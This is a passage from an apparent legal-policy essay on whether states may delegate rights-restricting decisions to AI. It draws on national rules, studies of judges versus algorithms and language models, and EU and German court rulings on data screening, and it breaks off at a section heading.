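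Small impacts on many people are also hard to assess. If a border system sends three million travellers a year to an extra ten-minute check, they lose 500,000 hours in total, though the inconvenience to each is brief. The directive mentions effects on communities as well as individuals, which gives a careful assessor some reason to count the total.

The directive does not apply to national security systems. A Canadian department would have to place its benefits software on the scale, but a security service would not have to do the same for software that rates citizens as dangerous.

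### Authorising one subject at a time

Estonia has let agencies automate decisions through the statutes that govern each sector. The Taxation Act allows the tax board to issue administrative acts without an official's direct involvement, and the unemployment insurance fund has legal authority to decide on benefits automatically. An agency without such a provision cannot rely on the tax board's. Germany's first condition similarly requires a legal provision that permits the automation.

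This method controls expansion into new subjects better than the others do. A ministry that wanted to extend its system from passports to firearms licences would have to return to parliament and explain why. The method also fits the rule against passing on a power, because the legislature itself has agreed to the transfer.

The method gives less guidance on decisions within each field. The subject "tax" can include both a reminder about a late form and an order to freeze a company's bank account, which could close the company within weeks. If the authorising provision mentions only the agency, it covers both. Legislators can avoid this by listing particular decisions, but they then need a way to choose them and will probably end up considering discretion or impact. The method also does not limit parliament, which could authorise the fourth stage of the passport example in a single sentence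 unless the constitution prevented it.

### Forbidding some delegation outright

Paragraph 51(10) of Russia's national AI strategy (presidential Decree 490 of 2019, February 2024 version) bars delegating "responsible moral choice" to AI systems, including any decision that could affect a person's life or health. It also bars delegating responsibility for the consequences, which always stays with a natural or legal person. Selivanova and Konopiy (2025) quote the paragraph in *Юридически значимые признаки искусственного интеллекта и их влияние на правовой статус решений*.

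An outright ban has a clear advantage over a scale because a ministry cannot avoid it by adjusting a score, but its wording is a weakness. Read literally, "capable of affecting" life or health covers a system that controls traffic lights, since a badly timed light can kill someone. Germany has long treated traffic signals as automated administrative acts, and nobody wants an official to approve each one. Cancelling a passport does not obviously affect life or health. A Russian ministry could argue that the ban does not cover it, a critic could reply that weighing a citizen's freedom against public safety is plainly a moral choice, and the ban's wording does not settle which of them is right.

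A second Russian rule, in the personal-data law, is easier to apply. It forbids basing decisions with legal consequences solely on automated processing, unless the person has consented in writing or a federal law allows it. It resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Selivanova and Konopiy would go further and always require consent before an authority delegates a legally significant decision to AI. This could work for benefits, where people want a quick answer, but hardly anybody would agree to let software cancel their passport. The two also propose a list of permitted fields, such as issuing reference information, and a register of the systems that may decide on behalf of the state, with part of it closed to the public to protect secrets.

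Recent legislation has not made the prohibition more precise. In February 2026 Izvestia reported on government proposals to reserve the final decision for humans in health care, the courts, education and public safety, according to Moscow 24's *Эксперт Варакин назвал профессии, в которых ИИ заменит человека в первую очередь*. The AI law that Russia adopted in July deals mainly with large models and support for Russian developers. Klerk.ru's *Законодательное регулирование ИИ* reports that the law contains no right to a human decision, no rules for dividing responsibility and no penalties. On 26 November President Vladimir Putin called for limits on what AI agents may do without human oversight, according to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*. He also proposed a new version of the national AI strategy, which the government last updated in 2024, according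 to Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ*.

### A law that orders detention

Suppose a parliament requires the authorities to detain any foreigner who overstays a visa by more than 30 days, without exceptions. Software compares the entry records with the calendar and issues the detention orders.

The law leaves no discretion, and checking whether 30 days have passed needs no judgement. With an authorising provision, the order would meet both conditions of section 35a. Germany's Basic Law would still rule it out, because only a judge may decide whether a deprivation of liberty is permissible and may continue. Estonia's parliament could also authorise the software, but the Estonian constitution does not allow anyone to be held for more than 48 hours without a court's permission.

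Under the Canadian directive, detention would almost certainly count as level III or IV, so an official would have to make the final decision. The Ukrainian guidance also calls for human confirmation, because the order concerns a particular person. The official could correct a wrong date. But if the woman overstayed because she was in hospital, the official would have no power to let her go, and would sign the same order the software would have issued.

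Russian authorities could argue that the legislature had already made the moral choice and that the software only counted days. But detention can damage a person's health, so the opposite reading of paragraph 51(10) is at least as plausible. The Russian constitution also requires a court decision for any detention longer than 48 hours.

The German discretion test suits taxes because there a fixed rule usually treats people fairly. With detention, a fixed rule is wrong in large part because nobody may consider whether the particular person needs to be locked up. The Strasbourg court has objected to automatically imposed travel bans for the same reason. A government that relied only on the discretion test could satisfy it by making the law harsher, for example by replacing "the minister may cancel a passport" with "the minister must cancel the passport of anyone whose danger score exceeds 0.7".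 That would remove the legal obstacle to automation, along with any chance for the citizen to have somebody consider her circumstances.

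## Whether better decisions are reason enough to delegate

A legislature can change most of the rules that stop software from deciding, so it matters whether it has good reason to. Justice Sohlberg left open in the Ramat Gan case whether greater reliability would be reason enough. Supporters of delegation think it would. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Officials make mistakes, treat similar cases differently and take too long.
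2. A wrong or late decision about someone's rights can itself violate those rights.
3. A state that can choose between two ways of deciding should use the more accurate one.
4. For some decisions, AI is more accurate than officials, or will be.
5. The state may therefore delegate those decisions to AI, and perhaps it must.

The argument that better decisions justify delegation is hard to dismiss because it rests on rights rather than savings. Suppose officials wrongly cancel 60 passports in every 1,000 cases, while an AI system would wrongly cancel 40 and miss no more of the dangerous people than officials do. If the ministry keeps its officials, 20 more innocent people in every 1,000 cases lose their freedom to travel. The necessity test applies to the measure, here the cancellation, and not to who chooses it, but those 20 people would still have a serious complaint.

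### How much officials differ and delay

American immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide who gets asylum. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by the nonpartisan research project TRAC, covers six years of their decisions. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

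Part of the gap between asylum judges comes from their cases, since some judges see more people who are in detention, have no lawyer or come from particular countries. But the cases cannot explain all of it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies that found extreme differences even where courts assign cases at random.

The same judge can also decide differently over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share of cases at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. Policy changed in those years, and the applicants may have changed too. The judges also had reason to worry about their jobs, because President Trump has removed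 judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*.

By June 2026 the courts were refusing 94.1% of applicants. At that rate judges cannot differ as much as they used to, so the courts have become more consistent, but this is not evidence that they have become more accurate. Supporters of delegation who object to variation between judges therefore still have to show that the software's decisions would be right.

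Psychologists and economists have found other weaknesses. In the experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges were prone to hindsight bias and to anchoring, which means shifting their estimates towards a number they have just seen. One early study found that judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. The most famous finding is less certain. A 2011 study, which *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites, found that favourable parole rulings became rarer during a session and more common again after the judges had eaten. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break.

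The complaint about delay is true of asylum. More than 600 judges face millions of pending cases, which take years to resolve, and an applicant with a good claim spends those years not knowing whether she can stay. But a state can also reduce delay by hiring people. Delay therefore supports delegation only where hiring would not help, as in combat, where a missile may arrive before anyone has read the report. In the passport case, who is harmed depends on which decision is late. A slow cancellation may endanger others but leaves the citizen free to travel, while she may lose the job if the state is slow to return her passport.

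### Whether algorithms predict better than judges

Bail offers the best test of the fourth premise because many American courts must by law base the decision almost entirely on the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial, and researchers can later check what released defendants did. They cannot check what jailed defendants would have done if released, a limitation they call the selective labels problem.

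Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by using data from New York City, which assigned defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their cases show how such people behave after release. The researchers then trained a model to predict misconduct. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the real judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model would have either cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more misconduct.

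*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied pretrial release decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. Judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

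The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The others had access to much the same information but were more easily distracted. After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain people who posed little risk.

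By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which seeing a risk tool's recommendations did not reduce a judge's error rate. The court gave the judge the recommendation in some first hearings, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. The judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. Following the tool automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

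These findings are compatible. The Wisconsin tool combines age with a few facts about criminal history, Kleinberg's model was much more complex, and judges vary in skill. The fourth premise can therefore be true of one system and group of officials but false of another. Most risk tools that courts use are also simple statistical formulas. In one review, six such tools for pretrial decisions scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure. A score of 0.70 means that, given a random defendant who went on to misbehave and a random one who did not, the tool rates the first as riskier 70% of the time. A modern AI system could do better or worse, so somebody has to test it on the decisions it would make.

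For passports, that test would be very hard to run. Few people lose a passport on security grounds, and if the ministry takes the citizen's, nobody finds out whether she would have joined the armed group. This also leaves officials without feedback on their decisions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that people fell furthest behind algorithms at predicting reoffending when they weren't told immediately whether they had been right. The ministry therefore cannot assume that its officials are good at this or show that software is better.

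### Language models on the same cases as judges

Unlike bail tools, which only predict, language models can also read a file, apply the law and write a judgment, and several researchers have given them the same cases as people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had been strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent, while law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like the judges, but none worked.

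Posner later described a further experiment on choice of law, where a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. He was not sure that this made them better judges, and asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

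In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases set a legal rule against what seemed fair in the circumstances. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide on the basis of justice. Asking the models to give reasons hardly changed the results. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

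All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may balance better. A ministry should check whether they do before relying on them, because the final part of the proportionality test consists of this kind of balancing. In the passport case, a model that treats the policy as decisive may give no weight to the citizen's job.

In Katz and Zamir's experiments, the models' answers also varied much less than people's. *Generative Gap Filling* found far more disagreement among people than among models, even when the models came from different developers and the instructions were worded differently. Such agreement is an advantage if the shared answer is right, but if it is wrong, a second model is unlikely to catch the mistake, and it will recur in every similar case.

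### What "accurate" means without an answer key

In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o was more accurate than the federal judges if the right answer is the one precedent supports, but less accurate if it is the one experienced judges would reach. We cannot determine from the experiment which standard to use, and lawyers have argued about that for a century.

Some official decisions do have an answer key. Either 30 days have passed since a visa expired or they have not. A forecast also has one, at least in principle, because the event will happen or it won't. But even a perfect forecast of risk leaves open how much risk justifies a restriction. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suspects would really join an armed group. A system that clears everyone is then 99% accurate, and useless. Now compare two more serious candidates:

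| | Wrongly cancelled passports | Dangerous people missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| AI system | 60 | 2 | 62 |

The officials make far fewer errors, but the system prevents two more departures while wrongly cancelling 30 more passports. Anyone who thinks it worth taking more than 15 innocent people's passports to stop one fighter should therefore prefer the system. Better data will not settle how many wrongful cancellations are acceptable to stop one fighter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about bail, where choosing a threshold for "high risk" is a value judgement. The argument from accuracy cannot justify that choice, whoever makes it.

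Agreement with past decisions is an imperfect substitute for an answer key, because a model trained to match them would copy any mistake that most of the judges shared. Kleinberg and colleagues did find some support for the method. A model trained only to predict what the judges would do produced less misconduct than the judges did, presumably because it ignored the passing distractions that affect a judge on a particular day. The method is barely usable for asylum, because somebody would first have to decide whether to train the model on the judge who grants 97% of applications or the one who grants 5%.

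Katz proposes to assess AI in such cases on five measures, which Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* lists as accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Sensitivity could be a useful measure for the ministry, which could give the system two versions of the passport file, one with the aunt and one without, and check whether the result changes as it should. Persuasiveness is a riskier measure because false material can also be persuasive, as the invented circular in Ramat Gan was until a lawyer looked for it. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) observes that AI already sounds like a judge and argues that judging involves much more than that.

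So the fourth premise holds best where a decision legally depends on a fact or forecast that someone can check. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, defends delegation on roughly these lines. He would let AI exercise discretion based on correlations, such as choosing which fruit sellers to inspect, under conditions that vary with how the decision affects the individual. Cancelling a passport depends partly on a forecast, but also on what the state may do to a person because of that forecast.

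The third premise has an exception that most supporters would accept. Courts exclude evidence obtained by torture even when it is true, which makes some verdicts less accurate. States evidently may give up accuracy for something more important. Anyone who raises the objection of principle has to show that having a human decide is important enough.

### Reasons for insisting on a human

Some critics would object to delegation even if the software never made a mistake. One such objection appeals to dignity, which German constitutional lawyers express by saying that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. On this view, a citizen who faces losing her passport should be able to address someone who can understand what she says and change their mind, and a system that matches her file to similar ones does not offer that.

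Being treated as a file is a real loss, but putting a human in charge does not always prevent it. An official with five minutes per case also treats people as files, as does one who must by law sign a detention order regardless of the circumstances. Respect for dignity is a reason for decisions to be made by someone with the time and power to respond to the person, which many people do not get from their governments now.

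Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), give a more political reason. They expect machines to outperform people eventually, so they look for a defence of human judgment that does not depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could be in the defendant's place, and this makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. Software could never be in that place because it has no liberty to lose.

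This argument works well for juries but less well for asylum or passport decisions, because an American judge will never need asylum in America and a minister with a diplomatic passport is not much exposed to passport policy. Decision-makers also find it easier to imagine themselves in some people's place than in others'. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges favour members of their own group, and the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment were moved by sympathy that had no bearing on the legal question. Part of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value may therefore cause the inconsistency that supporters of delegation complain about. Their argument is still a reason not to exempt decision-makers from the rules they apply to others.

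Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova (2021), in *Пределы принятия юридически значимых решений с использованием искусственного интеллекта* ("The limits of legally significant decisions using AI"), help to separate these objections from complaints about performance. They distinguish three kinds of limit on legal decisions by AI:

- Paradigmatic limits follow from what law is. On their account, law governs relations between subjects who have reason and free will, and AI is not such a subject, so a human must take part. They cite Joshua Davis's argument that whoever gives legal judgment must also be subject to the law.
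- Axiological limits follow from the values a legal system has adopted. Their example is European human-rights law, from which a Council of Europe committee derived a right to have a human review an AI decision.
- Pragmatic limits follow from the present state of the technology and from the nature of legal texts, whose words have blurred edges. "Undesirable activities" in the passport policy is such a phrase.

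Greater accuracy can remove pragmatic limits but not the other two. This distinction matters because people often defend a principle by pointing to errors, and that defence fails once the errors disappear. The paradigmatic limit, however, justifies less restriction than it may seem to. A traffic light changes what drivers may legally do even though, like a language model, it is not a subject of law. This is not a problem because a public authority installed the light and is responsible for it. If law needs a human subject, a human who authorises the system and takes responsibility for it might be enough. Arkhipov, Naumov and Smirnova require human participation but not a human decision in every case, and they accept that the paradigm could change.

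On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The passport case is covered because it concerns freedom. But "oversight" could mean either that an official makes each decision or that officials supervise a system that makes them, and these are different stages in the passport example.

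### The case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq looked for a general justification for such a right and did not find one. People want to take part in decisions about themselves, to get reasons and to have the state treat them as individuals. Huq thinks a right to a human decision is often a poor way to secure these things, since humans can fail at all three. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may be better justified. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to do the thing predicted.

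Calibration is worth demanding, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say very few studies of existing risk tools report it. But a calibrated score gives only the risk. The citizen may accept that people with files like hers join armed groups 10% of the time and still argue that 10% is too low to justify taking her passport, an objection the right Huq proposes would not address.

Cary Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, defends government automation. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that critics should judge software against human decision-making, which has its own hidden biases and failures, rather than against an ideal. Officials can also be corrupt or pursue private aims, which software does not do by itself. Coglianese accepts that an automated state would still have to give people a chance to be heard by a human.

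Huq and Coglianese are right that a human decision is not always valuable. Nobody is wronged when a machine calculates a car registration fee. Their arguments are weaker when the state restricts an important right based on a contested judgement about one person. Somebody then has to decide how much risk is too much and whether that person's circumstances make the usual decision wrong. The person affected has a strong claim that the decision-maker should be a human who can understand her reply and whom others can hold to account. That claim holds even if the official is no better at forecasting than an AI system, and the official may well use the system's forecast.

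In the opening example, 20 more people would wrongly lose their passports if the ministry kept its officials. The state can protect most of what they stand to lose without giving up the human decision. It could let software close cases in the citizen's favour and propose cancellations, which only an official could make. The system would propose 40 wrongful cancellations. An official who rejected ten of them would leave 30, and one who rejected none would leave 40, still fewer than the 60 that officials produced alone. The same rule for asylum would let software grant the clearest applications and leave every refusal to a judge, which could also shorten the queue.

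The rule's main drawback is to security, because an official who can reject proposed cancellations will sometimes reject a correct one, and a dangerous person will keep a passport. If the official's errors were frequent enough, a legislature might reasonably conclude that other people's lives outweighed the citizen's claim to a human decision. The claim is therefore strong but not absolute. A ministry that wanted to override it would have to show how many lives are lost because of human decisions, and passport cases seldom produce the evidence needed to show this.

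## Why the reach of rights restrictions makes delegation hard to justify

The more the state takes from people, the stronger their claim to a human decision. Hardly anyone minds if software calculates a parking fine, but few would accept a prison sentence from it. The reach of a restriction depends on how many people it affects, how deeply, how many of their rights it touches, and how long it lasts.

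### How far one cancellation extends

Cancelling the citizen's passport for six months formally limits one right of one person, but its effects go further. Her job takes her abroad every month, so her employer may replace her within weeks, and she will not get the job back when the ministry returns the passport. She cannot visit her aunt or go to her aunt's funeral, which affects her family life. If colleagues or neighbours learn why she stopped travelling, some will still see her as a terrorist suspect long after the security service has lost interest in her.

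The decision also affects people whose own passports are not under review. To rate the danger she poses, a system may analyse her messages to the man who joined the armed group, and perhaps those to her aunt and her colleagues. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that such processing interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police put through it. This is a person's right to control what others do with their personal data. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("Unconstitutional super-database"), argues that a serious interference occurs before any analysis, when the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool. Many of the people in that pool have never been under suspicion.

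Automation can itself extend the reach of a power. A ministry whose officials can each study 200 files a year has to choose whom to investigate. Software that reads travel records at almost no cost removes that limit, so the ministry can examine everybody.

### The argument from reach

Critics of delegation can turn these observations into an argument:

1. The further a restriction reaches, the stronger its justification must be.
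2. The justification must weigh the individual case.
3. A system that applies one learned rule to everyone does not do that weighing, or cannot show that it does.
4. The gravest restrictions are therefore the hardest to delegate.

Few lawyers dispute that a more serious restriction needs a stronger justification. The Court of Justice of the European Union assesses how serious an interference is and then checks whether the aim is important enough to justify it. Supporters of delegation can accept this and reply that the gravest restrictions often serve the most important aims, such as preventing a massacre. Great reach does not rule a restriction out, but the ministry then has to show that taking this particular passport would help to prevent a massacre.

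There are good reasons to consider how many people a measure affects, even if it is fair to each of them. EU judges considered a system for screening air passengers a serious interference with rights partly because it was untargeted and covered everyone who flew. An error rate that nobody would notice in a hundred cases can harm thousands of people when the system is applied to a million. A state that can watch everybody also has more power over its critics than one that must choose a few targets.

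The premise that restricting rights requires weighing the individual case is too broad. Speed limits bind all drivers, and nobody weighs each driver's reasons for hurrying. In *Animal Defenders International v UK* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a legislature may sometimes adopt a general rule even though it will produce hard cases. The legislature has then done the weighing in advance and in public. The premise would also rule out automated speeding tickets, so it would not explain why grave restrictions are harder to delegate than minor ones.

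The argument works better if the duty to weigh the individual case grows with the reach of the restriction. The duty is slight for a small fine and strong for a measure that singles out one person because of what officials think she will do. The Strasbourg rulings against automatic travel bans support this version of the argument.

### Officials follow rules of thumb too

The third premise is the most disputed, because officials too often fail to weigh individual cases. An overworked official may cancel a passport whenever the file shows two trips near the fighting and contact with a known fighter. The bail judges who believed they weighed many factors also did little weighing, since they almost always followed the prosecutor.

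A learned system may even distinguish between people more finely than an official does. It can use hundreds of details, and if people with relatives near the fighting usually turn out to be harmless, it may lower the citizen's score because of her aunt. The objection that a system applies one rule to everyone is therefore weak, since a complicated rule can treat nearly everyone differently.

But a danger score can tell people apart without weighing what they stand to lose, because it responds to whatever predicts danger. The citizen's job may predict very little and so barely change her score, although it is one of the best reasons not to take her passport. A language model could consider the job if the ministry asked it to, and could write a sensible paragraph about it. The ministry would still need evidence that the paragraph describes how the model reached its result. Officials' written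 reasons can mislead too, but a superior or a judge can question the official.

Unusual facts are another difficulty. Suppose the citizen made her second trip to take insulin to her aunt. A system that learned from past files may have seen nothing like it. An official can ring the clinic, and so could an AI agent if the ministry let it make enquiries, but a system that only scores files cannot.

The biggest difference is how far a mistake spreads. Suppose one of 20 officials with equal caseloads wrongly treats any relative near the fighting as a sign of guilt. The mistake affects 5% of the files, and the colleague who hears an appeal probably does not share it. If the ministry's only system makes the same mistake, every file is affected, and perhaps the appeals too.

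Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a mistake in this way using very simple software. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency concluded that this person had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and demanded repayment of benefits on the basis of A$13,000 in hidden income unless the person could prove otherwise. An official who looked at the payslips would have seen that the earnings stopped halfway through the year. The agency pursued more than 400,000 people for debts that had no proper legal basis, and in 2023 a royal commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

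The third premise should therefore be more modest. A system might weigh an individual case properly, but the state has to show that it does, and the further the restriction reaches, the stronger the evidence must be. This standard is hard to meet for passports because there are so few cases on which to test a system.

### Whether a learned rule can be a basis in law

Every restriction of a right needs a basis in law. When officials cancel a passport, the published policy provides that basis. If a machine-learning system decides, the outcome depends on numbers derived from past files, which the citizen cannot read as rules. In *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) question whether such decisions are lawful in the traditional sense, and give the example of police forces that use predictive tools without a clear statutory mandate.

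A ministry could answer that the policy remains the legal basis and that the system only applies it, as officials do, who also follow unpublished habits. This answer is reasonable where a policy lists precise grounds. It is weaker for the "undesirable activities" ground, because the system's decisions would determine nearly all of what those words mean in practice, and retraining could change that meaning without any announcement.

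The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) deals with this problem in a Belgian human-rights association's challenge to the system for screening air passengers. Airlines hand over the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, and a special unit in each country compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission, quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), says these criteria draw on past and current investigations to pick out passengers who fit certain abstract profiles. They are meant to find criminals and terrorists not yet known to the police.

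The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive behind the system but interpreted it narrowly. It read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems, which could change the criteria without human review. The court was concerned that nobody might be able to find out why such a program had picked out a passenger. An official would then find it hard to check the result, and the passenger might be unable to challenge it in court.

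The ruling seems to allow a system that learns its criteria once, after which people examine them and keep them fixed. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and says it may permit machine learning only under very strict conditions. A ministry could probably meet such conditions with a short formula that uses ten known factors, but it would have much more trouble with a large language model. Even if the model never changes, nobody can list the criteria it applies or the weight it gives each one.

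### Screening a million passport holders

The first two parts of the proportionality test require an important aim and a measure suited to it. Delegating a decision to an AI system does not change the aim, but the system's high accuracy can make the measure look better suited than it is. If very few people are dangerous, most of the people the system flags will be harmless, even if it is right 99% of the time.

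In a hypothetical example, a ministry screens 1,000,000 passport holders, of whom 10 plan to join an armed group. The system flags 99% of the dangerous people (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 dangerous people, so usually all of them, and 1% of the 999,990 harmless people, or about 10,000. Only about 10 of the roughly 10,010 people flagged would therefore be planning to join an armed group.

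The table shows how this result changes with the system's specificity and the number of people the ministry screens. Every row assumes 10 real threats and 99% sensitivity.

| People screened | Specificity | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 passport holders | 99% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 passport holders | 99.9% | about 1,000 | 1% |
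| 1,000,000 passport holders | 99.99% | about 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 existing suspects | 99% | about 10 | 50% |

The ministry could use the same system for the 1,000 suspects as for the million passport holders in the top row. A flag is much stronger evidence against a suspect, because one in 100 suspects is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 passport holders. So the more widely a state screens, the weaker its evidence against each person it flags. A ministry that has tested its system on suspects cannot assume that a flag will be equally strong evidence when it screens the whole population.

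Passenger screening in Europe has also produced many false alarms. In 2018 and 2019, officials who checked the automated matches found that at least five out of six were wrong. The matches were still right much more often than one time in a thousand, probably because the screening units also look for people already on wanted lists and for serious crimes that are more common than terrorism. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not find the system unsuitable, since it had helped to identify some dangerous passengers. But the court held that suitability essentially depends on the human check that follows, and that no authority may make a decision that adversely affects someone legally based on the automated result alone. It did not say what error rate would make screening disproportionate.

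How much the errors matter depends on what the state does to the people it flags. Ten thousand travellers could put up with a few extra questions at the airport. If the ministry cancelled all their passports for six months, harmless people would lose a combined 5,000 years of freedom to travel so that the ministry could stop ten others. Officials could study the files first, but at 200 files each, this would take 50 officials a year.

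A second automated check would reduce the 10,000 wrongly flagged people to about 100 if it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first. Two systems trained on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Whether delegation is the least restrictive means

The necessity test applies mainly to the cancellation, but delegation also has to pass it if the system needs data about many people, because collecting and analysing that data restricts their rights too. The ministry would have to consider whether it could protect the country equally well by using less data, examining only people already under suspicion, or leaving the cancellations to officials.

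The ministry has 10,010 files only because it screened everybody, which weakens any objection that its officials could never cope with so many. Five officials could study the files of 1,000 existing suspects in a year. By studying only these suspects, the ministry would lose the chance to find dangerous people who have never attracted suspicion, so it would need evidence that mass screening finds enough of them to justify examining everyone else.

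In the passenger case, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the screening but did not abolish it. A member state may extend the system to all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, it may cover only particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which there are specific indications. States could previously keep every passenger's records for five years, but they may now keep a passenger's records beyond six months only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. The units may compare the records only with databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert, because searching many other databases would give them a detailed profile of people who had merely booked a flight.

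Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that provisions in Hesse and Hamburg on how the police may analyse data they already hold were unconstitutional. The police in Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to link and search their databases. According to the Bavarian research institute bidt, the state used only a conventional algorithm, but its law was worded broadly enough to permit AI, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police would use AI. In the judges' view, the seriousness of an analysis depends partly on how intrusively the police obtained the data. According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), they wanted the police to use such technology only where there is an "identifiable danger".

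A legislature that wants to give the police more freedom to analyse data can therefore restrict which data they may analyse. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The analysis forgets nothing"), point out that the judges explained in detail how to do this and cannot understand why legislators have made so little use of the advice. A law that let the police search only the records of convicted burglars would need less justification than one that also included the records of every witness and victim.

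North Rhine-Westphalia has gone in the opposite direction. When the state introduced police data analysis in 2022, its backers stressed that the interference was slight because the police would not use AI. The new police law permits self-learning systems and allows the police to train AI. Bettina Gayk, the state's data protection commissioner, doubts that the law is constitutional and complains that the legislature took up none of her objections, according to netzpolitik.org's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW* (2026). If the absence of AI was a reason to consider the interference slight, the state should have imposed stricter conditions when it allowed AI.

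The federal government wants similar powers. In April 2026 the cabinet approved bills that would let the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police analyse large amounts of data with AI, match biometric data against the internet and train their own systems (Dr. Web, *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern*, 2026). In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* ("Ducking the questions of the digital age"), Rohrbach (2026) objects that officers could search vast amounts of data for a single piece of information, and that the bills leave human control and legal protection unresolved.

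Many of the state police laws also allow cameras that analyse people's behaviour or recognise faces in real time. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle* ("AI for everyone"), argues that these powers affect a considerable part of the population, although politicians present them as tools against saboteurs and extremists. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("New game, new luck"), reports that people have already brought constitutional complaints against two of the new laws on data analysis. The Constitutional Court will therefore probably have to say more about what legislatures may permit.

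### Who weighs the harm against the gain

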